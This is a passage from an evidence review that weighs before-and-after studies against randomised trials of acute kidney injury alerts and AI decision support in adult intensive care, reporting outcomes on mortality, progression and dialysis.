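The before-and-after results are more favourable. In *Does acute kidney injury alerting improve patient outcomes?*, Atia, Evison and colleagues (2023) compared the two years before a large British teaching hospital introduced its alert with the two years after. They matched 7,783 patients from each period on characteristics such as sex, other illnesses and existing kidney problems.

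| Outcome | Before the alert | After the alert | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressed to a higher stage within 7 days | 18.4% | 14.8% | < 0.001 |
| Dialysis within 30 days | 3.4% | 4.4% | < 0.001 |
| Died in hospital | 15.5% | 14.2% | 0.03 |
| Died within 90 days | 24.4% | 23.5% | 0.20 |
| Died within a year | 34.7% | 33.6% | 0.18 |

Atia and colleagues conclude that alerts can improve outcomes. The later period had 100 fewer hospital deaths but only 69 fewer deaths by day 90, so part of the improvement may be a change in where or when patients died. Before matching, the share of patients with stage 3 injury at first detection fell from 8.9% to 5.0%, so the later period seems to have included milder or earlier cases. Matching made the stages similar, but patients within a stage can still differ.

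A larger American study had a similar result. According to *Artificial intelligence and predictive models for early detection of acute kidney injury*, mortality among patients with kidney injury at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center fell from 10.2% to 9.4% after the centre introduced decision support. This relative fall of 8% is small enough that a gradual improvement in care or a few more mild diagnoses could have produced it.

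Wang and colleagues searched the literature up to November 2024 and pooled eight randomised trials and 14 non-randomised studies of kidney alerts. The relative risk of death was 1.02 in the trials (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.07) and 0.92 in the non-randomised studies (0.88 to 0.96). This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Unlike the sepsis trials, the kidney-alert trials rule out a benefit as large as the one in the non-randomised studies.

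The Welsh study can't exclude an 8% relative reduction in mortality either. From a mortality of 29.8%, that would be a fall of 2.4 percentage points, which is inside the study's confidence interval. Xie and colleagues say their findings favour the trials over the before-and-after studies. The results are consistent with the trials but don't add much precision.

*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (2024) reported that, across five studies, alerts were associated with 9% less progression to a higher stage of kidney injury, but the randomised and non-randomised results differed significantly. The British before-and-after study could shape the pooled result because it supplied nearly half of the 32,038 patients.

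Both pooled analyses found more dialysis with alerts. In the trials that Wang and colleagues combined, the relative risk was 1.13 (1.02 to 1.26). Doctors may have started necessary dialysis sooner, or given some patients dialysis they could have avoided. Mortality did not fall in the trials, so there is no sign that the extra dialysis saved lives.

### Ten randomised trials in adult intensive care

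Restricting a review to randomised trials removes most of these biases. Munoz and colleagues found ten trials of AI or other computerised decision support in adult intensive care, with about 100,000 patients in total. Eight reported an improvement in at least one process measure, such as adherence to a protocol, and two reported fewer deaths.

The more measures a trial has, the more likely it is to find an improvement in at least one. But even with five independent measures, chance alone would produce a significant difference in only two or three trials in ten, so many of these systems probably did change care.

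According to the review's abstract, one of the two trials with fewer deaths tested a sepsis prediction model and the other tested a machine-learning early warning system. The first is almost certainly the San Francisco trial, and the second is probably the CONCERN trial. Most trials of decision support in ICUs have enrolled only a few hundred patients, so CONCERN's size would help explain the review's total.

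If so, neither result is strong evidence that alerts save lives in adult intensive care, because the San Francisco result is fragile and most of the CONCERN patients were probably on wards.
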